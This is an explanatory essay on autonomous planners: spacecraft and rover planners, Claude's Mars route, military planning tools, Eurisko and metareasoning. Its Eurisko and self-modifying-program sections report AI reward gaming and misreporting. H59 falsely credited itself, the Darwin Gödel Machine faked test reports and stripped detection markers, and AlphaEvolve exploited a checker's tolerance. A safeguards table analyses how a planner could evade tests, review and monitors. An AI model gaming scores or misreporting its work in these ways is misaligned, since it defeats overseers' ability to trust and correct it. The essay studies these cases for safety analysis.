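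The operators could also steer Remote Agent by controlling what it observed. In March 1999, the managers decided that the camera had to stay on, because they worried about the thermal effects of switching it off. The scenario the team had tested for almost two years switched it off three times. The team already had a simulated fault in which the camera's switch was stuck, so they kept this fault active for the whole experiment. Remote Agent couldn't distinguish simulated faults from real ones, so the planner had to leave the camera on. The managers also wanted the engine used much less, so that the probe would stay on course for an asteroid it was due to pass in July, and the team cut the experiment from six days to two.

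The Remote Agent team couldn't test every situation beforehand. They managed only ten tests in four weeks on one of the most realistic test systems. So they ran most variations on simpler simulators, changing the goals, the faults and when the faults occurred, and used the realistic systems to test the expected course of events. These tests exposed between 100 and 200 bugs in 18 months. Since Remote Agent was an experiment, it didn't have to meet the testing standards for regular flight software.

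### The deadlock

Remote Agent took over at about 11 a.m. California time on Monday 17 May. According to a JPL statement in SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999), the team noticed at 7 a.m. the next day that Remote Agent hadn't commanded the ion engine to shut down as expected. The executive had stopped, but the probe and the rest of Remote Agent were working normally. The team collected diagnostic data and ended the run, with about 70% of the objectives achieved.

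The headline refers to the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it. Remote Agent failed in nearly the opposite way, when it stopped giving commands.

Two tasks in the executive were in *deadlock*, each waiting for a signal that only the other could send. The deadlock resulted from a *race condition*, a fault that appears only when two parts of a program act in a particular order.

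Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had found the same kind of fault two years earlier in another part of the code, as they describe in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*. A monitoring program there slept until something changed on the probe, then woke up and looked for problems. Before going back to sleep, it checked a counter to see whether anything new had happened in the meantime. The table shows the order of events that triggers the fault.

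| Order | Monitoring program | Rest of the software |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finds no new events on the counter | |
| 2 | | Signals a new problem, which raises the counter |
| 3 | Goes to sleep until the next event | |

The monitoring program then remains inactive despite the problem. Programmers can prevent this by making steps 1 and 3 a single unit that nothing can interrupt.

Havelund and colleagues found the fault with SPIN, a *model checker*. A model checker goes through every state that another program can reach, much like an exhaustive search of the delivery problem's 48 states. It looks for a way that the program could break a rule, whereas a planner looks for a state in which the goal is true. The researchers spent 12 person-weeks reducing about 3,000 lines of code to a simplified model of 500 lines. SPIN then needed at most 20 seconds for each search. The work exposed five errors,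 which the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found.

The code that failed in flight had not been part of this analysis, and more than 300 hours of testing on JPL's flight test system had missed the fault. After the failure, the researchers tried to find the fault without any contact with the people debugging the probe. They read the code, picked out a suspicious section, modelled it, and found the deadlock with a newer model checker.

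The Remote Agent team had located the fault by Tuesday afternoon and written a correction, but the mission's managers decided not to send it because they thought it had not been tested enough and the fault was very unlikely to recur. On Friday, Remote Agent ran a new six-hour scenario without the correction and achieved the remaining 30% of its objectives.

Bernard and colleagues wrote that Remote Agent posed the same kind of risks as conventional flight software, and that its behaviour was predictable within certain limits. McHale, a trade journalist, reported that Bernard also pointed out that Remote Agent couldn't learn. Bernard added that NASA's leaders were not ready to give a program complete control of a spacecraft worth millions of dollars.

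### MAPGEN and the 2004 Mars rovers

The operators of Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed on Mars in 2004, used a planner on Earth rather than one on board like Remote Agent's. Every Martian day, a team member used a program called MAPGEN to arrange the activities that scientists had requested for the next day. The plan had to stay within limits on energy and other resources and obey the flight rules for operating the rover safely.

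Earlier planning software mainly simulated a handmade plan and listed any flight rules the plan broke. MAPGEN enforced the rules while a person was still editing the plan. If someone moved a photograph to a later time, the program could move other activities to keep the plan within the rules. It also worked out when the rovers should wake up, according to SpaceNews.

People made the final decisions. Bresina, Jonsson and colleagues write that the team had to approve the plan before anyone turned it into low-level commands, which engineers then validated and sent to the rover. The mission used MAPGEN for most of its planning, according to JPL, and the tool let engineers build more complex plans than before.

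MAPGEN could enforce only the rules and constraints it was given. Engineers used a separate editor to enter the constraints for a particular plan, such as which activity had to come before another. If they forgot one, the program could produce a plan that was valid but useless, and a person had to notice.

MAPGEN's search software, EUROPA, came from the same line of development as Remote Agent's planner. In 1999, an early version controlled a probe for most of a day without anyone approving its plans. Five years later, a newer version only helped people edit their own plans. How much control the planner had depended on what engineers connected it to, as Tallinn had argued about tools and agents.

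### Layers of checks on Earth Observing-1

NASA gave a planner control again on Earth Observing-1, a satellite that photographed the Earth's surface. Its software, the Autonomous Sciencecraft, looked for events such as volcanic eruptions and floods in the satellite's own images. If it found one, a planner called CASPER could change the schedule to take more pictures of the same place. CASPER flew on the satellite for more than 12 years between 2003 and 2017 (Reich and Chien, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars*), whereas Remote Agent's experiment lasted only two days.

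CASPER decided which observations to make and when, but several layers of software stood between it and the hardware. An instrument that stays on too long can overheat, for example, and each layer guarded against this separately:

| Layer | Protection against overheating |
|---|---|
| Operators on the ground | Checked that every command to switch the instrument on had a matching command to switch it off in time |
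| CASPER | Planned the two commands together, no further apart than the limit |
| Executive | Measured how long the instrument had been on and switched it off if necessary |
| Flight software | Shut the instrument down if everything else had failed |

If the limit in CASPER's model was wrong, the lower layers still protected the instrument, because they didn't depend on that model. But the layers protect only against dangers engineers have thought of, and only if they don't all share the same mistake.

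Before the flight, the team tested the software on expected scenarios, then varied the numbers in them, and then also varied how events unfolded. Reich and Chien thought this wouldn't be enough for a Mars rover, whose surroundings and activities are much less predictable than a satellite's.

### Perseverance's onboard planner

When the rover Perseverance landed on Mars in February 2021, its operators at first gave every activity a fixed start time and extra time in case it took longer than expected. This wasted a lot of time and energy. On the older rover Curiosity, activities had used 28% less than planned on average, according to Parjan (2024).

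On 5 October 2023, the Onboard Planner software took over the rover's schedule. It decides when activities start, when to heat motors and instruments, when the rover sleeps, and whether there is enough time and energy for optional activities. According to a JPL presentation, operators still choose the activities and set limits, including a minimum and maximum battery charge. Scientists worried about losing control, so the developers assured them that the planner only adjusts times and "YOU control the content" (Waldram, 2025, *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*).

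The planner's search is weak because the rover's computer has about one-fiftieth of the power of a mobile phone and a search should take less than 30 seconds. The planner places one activity at a time and never goes back to move an earlier one, even if this would make room for another. It makes up for this by revising the schedule about 16 times a day, for example when an activity fails or ends early.

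Nobody on Earth approves these revisions, so Perseverance's planner isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense.

The planner also competes with other programs for computing time. With too low a priority, it would finish too late to use the time it had saved, so the engineers gave it a high priority. They also limited how often it could run, because it could otherwise have kept other critical software from running. That could have happened even though no plan would have called for it and the planner couldn't gain processor time by planning.

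Unlike the delivery planner, Perseverance's planner has a model that includes the computer it runs on. The model represents whether this computer is awake or asleep, and the planner schedules when it wakes and sleeps. It often schedules sleep because the rover uses more energy than it generates when awake.

Sometimes the planner instead keeps the computer on longer than any activity requires. Waldram explains that the battery charges while the rover sleeps, and the planner must not let it charge beyond 99.999%. One way to prevent this is to keep the rover awake so that it uses energy. The engineers didn't entirely welcome this approach, because it drains the battery more than getting rid of the excess electrically would.

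An upper limit on battery charge sometimes makes the planner keep its own computer running, which looks like Omohundro's drive for self-preservation. At other times, the same limits on energy make it put the computer to sleep. Including a planner's own hardware in its model is therefore not enough to make the planner dangerous.

### Testing and gradual release

The engineers began testing the Onboard Planner in October 2021. They ran 182 test cases and found 59 problems. Some tests used plans that the rover had already carried out on Mars, converted into the new format. To prove that the scheduling program always finishes, the engineers showed that each part of it can take only a limited number of steps.

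The team left out some useful features to keep testing manageable. One would have let the planner predict how long its own search would take, so that it could commit to less of the old schedule in advance, but Reich and Chien report that the gain wasn't worth the added complexity. Other features, including one that lets the planner lengthen activities, are in the software but remain switched off.

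Between May and July 2023, the planner controlled the rover in three trials:

| Trial | What the planner controlled |
|---|---|
| 1 | About 30 minutes of dummy activities that didn't move any machinery. The trial included aborting activities that ran too long and deactivating the planner's plan. |
| 2 | More dummy activities, together with radio contact, sleeping, waking and heating |
| 3 | A whole Martian day of real engineering and scientific work |

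More than 150 staff took part in training. When regular use began in October, the planner could start activities earlier or later but had to keep them in order. Later, the team let it reorder activities and add optional ones. Waldram writes that lifting the early restrictions became the team's main priority once operators had seen that the planner did what they told it to.

By 25 September 2025, the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 Martian days (Chien, *Trusted AI on Mars*, 2025). The mission had returned to the old method only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars and during a software update. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports that the planner raised the rover's scientific productivity by more than 10%, and *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026) says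 that it has significantly reduced idle time.

In the planner's first 16 months or so, the mission recorded 159 anomalies of all kinds. Waldram links 25 of them to the new system, which includes the planner and new ground software and procedures. None of them led the team to stop using it. Six involved activities that failed or didn't go as planned. The planner's own code caused one of these and contributed to another. Most of the rest came from errors in the description given to the planner, in heating instructions that people and scripts had prepared on Earth, rather than from errors in its search.

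### A route planned by Claude

The Onboard Planner decides when Perseverance drives, but people usually plan its route. For 28 years, human drivers had planned routes for NASA's Mars rovers by studying images of the ground and marking *waypoints*, usually no more than 100 metres apart. In December 2025, JPL's engineers tried giving this task to Claude.

JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the AI in the demonstration received images from a Mars orbiter and measurements of the ground's slope. It identified bedrock, boulders, sand ripples and other features, and produced a continuous path with waypoints. Before sending the commands to Mars, the engineers ran them through a "digital twin", a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables.

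The rover drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December. JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026) reports that it had driven more than 45 kilometres by October 2026, so the two drives made up about 1% of that distance.

Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* describes how Claude planned the drive. The engineers first gave it data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude built the path from ten-metre segments, criticised its own work, revised it, and wrote the commands in a special language for rovers. It did not steer Perseverance, which has its own system for avoiding obstacles between waypoints.

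JPL announced that the AI created the route without input from human route planners, but Anthropic reports that JPL's drivers reviewed the route and made minor changes. At one point, the route led through a narrow corridor with sand ripples on both sides. The drivers divided the route more precisely there because pictures from the rover's cameras showed the ripples more clearly than the satellite images Claude had used. Sand can trap a rover permanently, as it did Spirit in 2009.

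The people who made the correction had information that Claude didn't. A simulation can check a route only against the terrain entered into it, just as VAL can check a plan only against the domain file. Better images might have let Claude avoid the problem, but the drivers would still have had to check whether the images were good enough.

According to Anthropic, JPL's engineers estimated that using Claude this way would halve the time needed to plan routes. Two drives are too few to show how often Claude would make a serious mistake. *Le rover Perseverance roule désormais presque seul sur Mars* (Loupia, August 2026) reported that NASA was testing a new AI tool for preparing routes, which suggests that such planning was not yet routine.

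Claude can do far more than choose waypoints, but in this project the only output it supplied for use on Mars was a route, which the engineers could simulate, compare with pictures and change. The arrangement was therefore much like MAPGEN's, although Claude is a very different kind of program.

### Deploying an army

After Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the United States had to move a large force to Saudi Arabia. Military staff describe such a deployment in a long table that lists what has to move, from where, to where and by when. A program called DART (Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool) helped them edit this table and calculate whether the available ships and aircraft could carry everything on time.

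DART handled up to 50,000 vehicles, people and items of cargo at once. It could produce a plan in hours that would have taken weeks with older methods. DARPA, the Pentagon research agency that had funded DART, later said that this one application had more than repaid the agency's 30 years of spending on AI. DARPA was judging its own investment, and the estimate depends heavily on what the deployment would have cost without DART.

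Staff officers could change DART's plans, and commanders decided whether to use them. DART didn't give orders to ships or soldiers. Its plans used a few familiar kinds of action, such as loading, moving and unloading, so it resembled a very large version of the delivery planner. A later system, the Joint Assistant for Deployment and Execution (JADE), helped staff build new deployment plans from stored ones.

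Language models have since widened what planning software can suggest. In March 2025, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for a project called Thunderforge, with Microsoft and the defence company Anduril as partners. It combines language models with simulations to help military staff develop and compare courses of action. The project was to begin at the US European and Indo-Pacific commands. Scale AI said that the system would operate under human oversight, while the Pentagon stressed that it would make planning much faster.

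These two aims can conflict, because careful review takes time. A JPL driver could compare Claude's route with photographs of a few hundred metres of ground, but a plan for a military operation may depend on thousands of assumptions about supplies, weather and enemy actions, many of which nobody can check in advance. "Human oversight" could mean that officers examine these assumptions or merely that someone approves a summary.

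A language model can propose anything it can put into words, so its reviewers also have to catch proposals that DART couldn't have made, such as deceiving an ally or seizing a port. DART's narrow model included no such actions.

### Errors and hidden aims

The same safeguards recur in most of these cases, and the engineers intended them mainly to deal with errors. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) describes their purpose for Perseverance as achieving the mission's objectives and protecting the rover. Only some of the safeguards would also restrain a planner that had aims of its own.

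| Safeguard | Against errors | Against a planner with aims of its own |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules in the planner's model | Effective if the rules and the model are right | Effective only if the planner's search really follows them |
| A short list of commands | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Separate software that can block commands or stop the planner | Effective for known dangers | Effective if the planner can't influence that software or the people who control it |
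| Simulations and short trials | Find faults that appear under test conditions | Can fail if the planner recognises a test and behaves differently |
| Human review of plans | Finds mistakes that people can recognise | Can fail if the planner makes harmful steps look harmless |

Trials and simulations worked well for Perseverance because its planner uses the same search everywhere. If it handles a cold motor correctly in a simulator, it will do the same on Mars given the same inputs. The engineers could therefore give it more freedom after each successful stage. A good record would be weaker evidence if the planner wanted more freedom for its own purposes, because it would then have a reason to behave well until the restrictions were gone.

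The simulated camera-switch fault on Deep Space 1 also depended on the planner accepting its observations as true. Remote Agent had no fluent to represent whether the operators were simulating the fault, and no action for finding out. A system with information about how engineers test spacecraft might infer that the fault could be simulated, and if its goal required the camera to be off, it could look for another way to cut the power.

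Remote Agent and Perseverance's planner made and carried out new plans without human review, so review can't explain why they were harmless. Their safety also didn't depend on never failing. The engine stayed on when Remote Agent's executive stopped, and Perseverance's planner wasted energy when it avoided overcharging the battery. Neither program could have deceived an operator to get around an obstacle, because their models didn't include operators and their commands reached only the spacecraft's equipment.

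## Was Eurisko a symbolic search program that escaped its designer's intentions?

The engineers who tested Perseverance's planner could rely on it to search the same way on Mars as in the simulator. Eurisko, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat conceived in 1976, by contrast changed its own rules while it ran. Like a classical planner, it had no neural network and worked with symbols that a person had defined. Yet one of the rules it wrote earned a nearly perfect score by crediting itself with discoveries it hadn't made.

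### AM, the program before Eurisko

Eurisko grew out of AM (Automated Mathematician), a program Lenat wrote for his doctorate at Stanford. AM had no goal state to reach. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) reports that Lenat gave it 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and several hundred *heuristics*. In classical planning, a heuristic estimates the distance to a goal, but in AM and Eurisko it is a rule of thumb for making discoveries. One heuristic was to look for examples of a new concept, and another was to study the inverse of an interesting function.

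AM stored each concept as a *frame*, a record with named slots for details such as its definition and examples. It also kept an *agenda*, a list of tasks ranked by the strength of the reasons for doing them. The program repeatedly took the top task and applied the relevant heuristics, which could fill in a slot, create a concept or add tasks.

In this way, AM got from sets to numbers and from addition to multiplication. The heuristic about inverses led from multiplication to divisors, and a heuristic about extreme cases led to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. After about 200 discoveries, AM began to define concepts like numbers that are both odd and even. The share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to less than 10%.

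In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained both AM's success and its decline by the way it represented concepts. Each definition was a program in the language Lisp. The definition of "set of sets", for example, checked that something is a set and that all its members are sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" in both places, it got lists of lists, also a sensible concept. Lisp is so close to mathematics that small changes to short Lisp programs often produce useful mathematics. But as AM built on its own results, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and small changes rarely led to anything useful.

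### Heuristics that change heuristics

Lenat thought that AM had also run out of suitable heuristics, because it still used rules about sets after it had moved on to numbers. So in Eurisko he gave each heuristic its own frame, so that the program could apply heuristics to heuristics.

At first, the results were terrible. Each heuristic had an IF slot and a THEN slot, many of them with more than a page of code, and changing part of such a large block usually broke it. Over six years, Lenat replaced these two slots with dozens of specialised ones. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics.

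Lenat describes one change that Eurisko made to a heuristic called H12:

1. The program had used H12 many times. Another heuristic recommended generalising any operation with a long record of success, so Eurisko put "generalise H12" on an agenda.
2. When this task reached the top, a further heuristic found the word AND in the slot that holds H12's quick test of relevance. It replaced AND with OR, which created a new heuristic, H12′.
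3. H12′ passed the quick test much more often than H12, but it didn't pass the full test any more often, so the change achieved nothing.
4. Eurisko deleted H12′ and wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in an IF slot. Another said never to generalise the quick test at all.
5. Most of these rules were probably too strict, so the program followed each of them only some of the time and recorded the results. It eventually kept the first rule and a variant of the second.

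Every frame also had a *worth* between 0 and 1,000. Other things being equal, Eurisko gave priority to heuristics with a higher worth. It raised or lowered these numbers according to how useful each heuristic or concept had proved.

### The Traveller tournaments

Eurisko's best-known results came from a war game called Traveller. Each player spends a budget of a trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. The fleets then fight, and their designs mostly decide who wins. A ship has about 50 characteristics, many with around ten possible values, which gives roughly 10⁵⁰ possible ships.

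Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, such as armour, agility and damage, to describe the game. Eurisko started with a conventional fleet of 20 large ships, changed it, and simulated battles between the old and new versions. After each battle, it compared the two fleets, wrote possible design rules that would explain the result, and tested them against earlier battles and new ones. Johnson reports that it simulated about 10,000 battles, each lasting 2 to 30 minutes.

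One of the rules it arrived at was to choose values that are nearly, but not quite, extreme. The fleet for the 1981 national tournament had 96 ships. Most were slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. Most opponents brought about 20 large ships with one huge gun each, and a typical battle went like this:

| Exchanges of fire | Opponent's ships | Eurisko's ships |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 96 |
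| 1 | 15 | 81 |
| 2 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 1 | 46 |

The next exchange destroyed the last enemy ship. After the first battle, most opponents surrendered within minutes.

The fleet also included a tiny, agile ship with no useful weapons. In one of the simulations, a lifeboat had been the only survivor of a fleet because nothing could hit it. In the final, Lenat told his opponent that if his own fleet was losing, he could leave only this ship at the front, repair the others behind it and restart the battle. The opponent surrendered without fighting.

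Other designs exploited small flaws in the rules. When a shot hit the crew, the number of people on board fell to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board. The first hit reduced the crew to 100, which was still enough.

For 1982, the organisers changed the rules and banned the repair of damaged ships. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final version only a week or so before the tournament. Many old designs were illegal or useless under the new rules, but the "nearly extreme" rule still worked. Eurisko's new fleet consisted mainly of fast ships with no armour, and it won again. Lenat said one new tactic was for a damaged ship to sink itself so that it wouldn't slow the fleet. The organisers then said they would end the tournaments if Lenat entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

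Lenat supervised Eurisko in the work that led to these victories. He read the results about every 12 hours of running time, deleted heuristics he considered wrong, and rewarded those he understood and liked. He estimated that he deserved 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and said neither could have won alone. He also said the program came up with all the innovative designs.

Eurisko did not escape Lenat's intentions, because he wanted to win the tournament and welcomed any legal way to do it, but its play did go against the intentions of the people who wrote the game's rules. A human player's similar but less extreme fleet took second place in 1981, so people could find some of the same weaknesses in the rules.

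### The heuristic that credited itself

H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko wrote, defeated Lenat's intentions. It quickly reached nearly the highest possible worth, which excited Lenat and his colleagues, but they couldn't see what it was doing so well. After watching it carefully, they found that whenever a new conjecture received a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

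Suppose a scoring rule starts every heuristic at 500 points and adds 50 each time a good conjecture lists that heuristic as a discoverer.

| Heuristic | Good conjectures it made | Good conjectures that list it | Worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 700 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 650 |
| H59 | 0 | 7 | **850** |

The formula gives the right answer for the names on the lists, but the lists are false. Protecting only the formula would not have stopped H59, because it could still have edited the lists.

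Lenat found this kind of trick particularly hard to prevent. The heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code, so they could have changed any safeguard he added. He finally created a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify.

Eurisko contained almost no information about the world beyond the subjects it worked on, apart from crude profiles of its users. H59 didn't need such information, because everything it used was inside the program. The list of discoverers was ordinary data, which heuristics were built to change. The delivery planner can't cheat in this way because none of its sixteen actions edits the list of goal facts. H59 really did raise its own worth, whereas the exploitation of learned models depends on a false prediction.

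Eurisko ran heuristics with a high worth more often, so any rule that raised its own worth would tend to spread, even if it arose by accident. H59 could therefore benefit from taking credit without first predicting that it would. A classical planner, by contrast, chooses a step because its model predicts that the step will help.

Another heuristic, part of an experiment that Lenat called ill-advised, was to delete all machine-written heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. Eurisko happened to delete this one among the first, which solved the problem. Years later, Lenat recalled that the program had sometimes changed its rules to give avoiding errors as much weight as making discoveries. It could then satisfy them by doing nothing for the rest of the night. To prevent this, he added a rule that Eurisko couldn't change.

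### What happened when Eurisko edited its own code

Omohundro predicted that advanced AI systems would try to improve their own software. Lenat gave Eurisko unusually good opportunities to do this, since frames described about half of its own functions. A classical planner normally has no representation of itself.

The results were modest. Lisp has two tests for equality, EQUAL and the faster EQ, which sometimes gives a different answer. Eurisko detected that the two were related and began replacing one with the other in its own code. Using EQ occasionally made the program faster, but most of those replacements caused errors. In further experiments, Eurisko found atoms, the basic symbols of Lisp, and damaged the system it was running on by overwriting data attached to them.

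Lenat had also hoped that Eurisko would improve how it chose topics, tasks and heuristics, but its attempts always produced bugs. He concluded that large programs are so finely balanced that a random change is far more likely to break them than to improve them. So although Eurisko could change its own code, it lacked the understanding it needed to improve itself.

Eurisko's handling of user instructions looks more worrying today. Lenat wrote that the user "can request but never demand". Eurisko put a user's instructions on the agenda with a very high rating, but a task with a still higher rating could come first. Lenat gave the program this independence on purpose, partly because AI researchers enjoyed watching it. Eurisko dealt with interruptions quickly only because it had rules for being courteous, and since it could revise its rules, it could in principle have revised those too. Lenat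 doesn't report that this happened, and he kept the power to delete rules every morning.

### How good is the evidence?

The tournament victories were public, and a games magazine printed the details of the 1981 fleet. The evidence for H59 and the other strange heuristics comes from Lenat himself. Johnson's article doesn't independently confirm it, because it relies on Lenat's papers and an interview with him.

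Other researchers had already complained that they couldn't tell how AM worked. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of a large, impressive-looking program whose techniques were "somewhat obscure". Its published rules included terms such as "very similar" with no explanation of how the program measured similarity. If much of the mathematical skill lay in such details, the simple system of agenda and heuristics explained less of that skill than it seemed to.

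Lenat and Brown replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They admitted that Lenat should have provided the code, and that pieces of code they had considered trivial, such as the test for similarity, contained a lot of mathematical knowledge. In explaining AM's success, they again emphasised the close fit between Lisp and mathematics. They thought AM's main limitation was that it couldn't find new heuristics for the fields it entered.

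Eurisko had some success finding new concepts and heuristics, but not in every field. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts. Lenat judged 200 of them interesting, including 11 valuable heuristics, but none was a powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. The program did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, a field that people had hardly explored, though only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg point out that someone had to enter many concepts and heuristics for each new field.

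Few people tried to repeat the work. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, observed that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but no automated super-mathematicians had followed. Haase was developing Cyrano, a new version of Eurisko, at MIT. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, considered AM a success because it did interesting new things, but a "methodological failure" because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain them.

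Lenat never published Eurisko's code, and in later years he said he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after his death, a programmer found it in Stanford's public archives. In *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, White_Flame describes searching for file names that Lenat had mentioned in his thesis. The archive had kept the files behind a password, which it removed when Lenat died. Another programmer got Eurisko running on a simulated Lisp machine with almost no changes.

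So far, the recovery has confirmed that the program exists and runs. *EURISKO*, by seveno4, explains how to install and start it but reports no experiments. According to the forum discussion *Eurisko lives*, the people working on the code promised to release the Traveller part later. A new run could show whether rules like H59 arise often, but it could not reproduce the tournament work exactly without a record of what Lenat deleted and rewarded each morning.

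### Modern programs that revise programs

Two systems from 2025 use a method similar to Eurisko's, but a language model writes the changes. The model is trained on a great deal of working code, so its changes break a program much less often than Eurisko's did.

In AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in 2025, people supply a program and a way to score it. A language model proposes changes, a computer scores each new version, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969. Unlike Eurisko's heuristics, AlphaEvolve's candidate programs don't include the code that scores them.

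This separation doesn't prevent gaming if the scoring has a flaw. The mathematician Terence Tao, who tested AlphaEvolve with several colleagues, described a problem that called for points at equal distances from one another. Their checking program accepted distances that were equal to within a tiny margin. AlphaEvolve put many of the points in almost the same place, so the distances between them differed by less than that margin. Eurisko exploited the Traveller rules in much the same way with its 101-person crews.

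The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to H59. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a program that uses a language model to write software, and let it rewrite its own code. They tested each new version on programming tasks and kept a growing collection of versions to build on. On one set of real software problems, the success rate rose from 20% to 50% with the same language model.

Some versions falsely reported that they had run tests. Zhang and colleagues then rewarded versions that made fewer false reports, which they detected with the help of special markers in the program's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Like H59, it changed the records that the scoring formula depended on rather than the formula itself.

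### What Eurisko is a counterexample to

H59 shows that a program can cheat on the measure its designer gave it without having a neural network or a detailed model of the world. Classical planners use symbols and search, as Eurisko did, but they can't edit their own goals or scores, so their harmlessness doesn't show that all symbolic search programs are harmless.

The case is much weaker evidence that such programs seek power. H59 did gain something like a resource, because heuristics with higher worth got more of the computer's time, but that time came from other heuristics in the same program. Eurisko had no rule for obtaining a second computer, and extra computing time from outside would not by itself have raised any heuristic's worth. When Eurisko stopped working for a night or designed ships that sank themselves, it did the opposite of what we would expect from a drive for self-preservation.

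Lenat kept control partly because he could read Eurisko's rules. He could watch H59, see which slot it changed, and delete the rule. But his daily inspections also favoured any rule that looked good to him, whether or not it was good. A rule that copied itself back into the program after he deleted it would have had an even greater advantage. It would have resisted correction, at least inside the program, even if it contained no information about Lenat. Lenat reports no such rule, but a program that can write its own rules and keeps those that survive could produce one.

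## What changes when a planner reasons about its own computation?

Eurisko gave more of the computer's time to heuristics with a high worth. The delivery planner does not choose how to divide its computing time. It searches until it finds a plan, and its model has no fluent for the time this takes. *Metareasoning* is reasoning about which computation to do next and when to stop. A planner that does this has to represent its own use of time, so its model describes at least part of the planner.

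### The value of another second

In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed controlling a chess program's search by how much each computation would be likely to improve the choice of move. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea into a theory of *rational metareasoning*, which they set out most fully in 1991. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, treated a step of search as a decision like any other, with a benefit and a cost:

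value of computation = expected value of the best action afterwards − value of the best action now − cost of the time

Suppose a planner has a workable plan, and another second of search has a 0.3 chance of improving it by 4 points. If a second's delay subtracts 1 point, the expected net gain from searching is 0.3 × 4 − 1 = 0.2, so the planner continues. If the delay subtracts 1.5 points, the expected net gain is −0.3, so it stops and uses the plan it has.

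*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999) lists two cases in which a computation isn't worth doing: when it takes more time than it saves, and when it cannot make a difference. In the delivery problem, driving to B is the only action available at the start, so no amount of search can change the first step. Alpha-beta pruning uses the same principle when it skips a reply that can't affect which move is best.

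*Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control* (Russell, 1990) tested the method on the board game Othello. Russell's program played against an alpha-beta search that used the same scoring formula.

| Opponent's search depth | Games won by Russell's program | Games won by alpha-beta | Positions examined by Russell's program | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 moves | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
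| 6 moves | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

Eight games are too few to show which program was stronger at the greater depth, but Russell's program needed to examine only about one-sixtieth as many positions. That count excludes the work of deciding which position to examine next. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* points out that metareasoning takes time too, and that choosing the best computations is often harder than solving the original problem. Practical programs therefore use approximations.

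### Stopping too early

The usual approximation is to evaluate each computation as if it were the last. Russell and Wefald used it in their Othello program, although they showed that it doesn't hold in general.

Suppose the plan to drive by road is worth 10 points. A shortcut with two tight corners is worth 18 points if the truck can get round both and 0 otherwise. Each corner has a 50% chance of being passable. The planner can check a corner by simulating the truck's turn, but each simulation subtracts 0.5 points.

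| Computation | Expected gain | Expected cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Simulate the first corner only | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Simulate the first corner, then the second if the first is passable | 2 | 0.75 | **1.25** |

One simulation can't change the decision. Even if it shows that the first corner is passable, the shortcut is worth only 9 on average, so the planner would still choose the road. A planner that looks only one computation ahead therefore stops immediately and misses the gain from running both simulations.

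*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) avoids this mistake by treating the whole deliberation as a Markov decision process. Its states are the results of the computations so far. In each state, the program can either do another computation, which reduces its reward by a fixed amount *c*, or stop and receive the expected value of the action that now looks best. The best policy for this *metalevel decision process* takes account of sequences of computations, such as the two simulations.

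Hay and colleagues proved that the one-step estimate can stop too early but never too late. If it favours another computation, so does the best policy. They also proved a limit on how much the best policy computes:

expected number of computations ≤ value of perfect information / *c*

Knowing both corners in advance would be worth 2 points in the example, so the limit on the average number of simulations is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The best policy runs 1.5 on average. A single decision can take more simulations than the limit, because if the results keep cancelling out, the program remains as uncertain as at the start, and the time it has already used is no reason to stop. It can then use more computation on a decision than the decision is worth, although it will eventually stop with probability 1.

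Solving the full process is rarely practical. Hay and colleagues proposed a compromise in which the planner considers any number of computations, but only about one action at a time. This would be enough for the shortcut, because both simulations concern the same route.

*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that learns to estimate the value of a computation from two limits. The lower limit is the benefit of one computation alone, and the upper limit is the benefit of perfect information. In the example, these are 0 and 2. On a simple test of when to stop deliberating, the program scored at most about 5% below the best possible policy and on average 20% above the one-step rule.

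### Simulated moves cost nothing on the board

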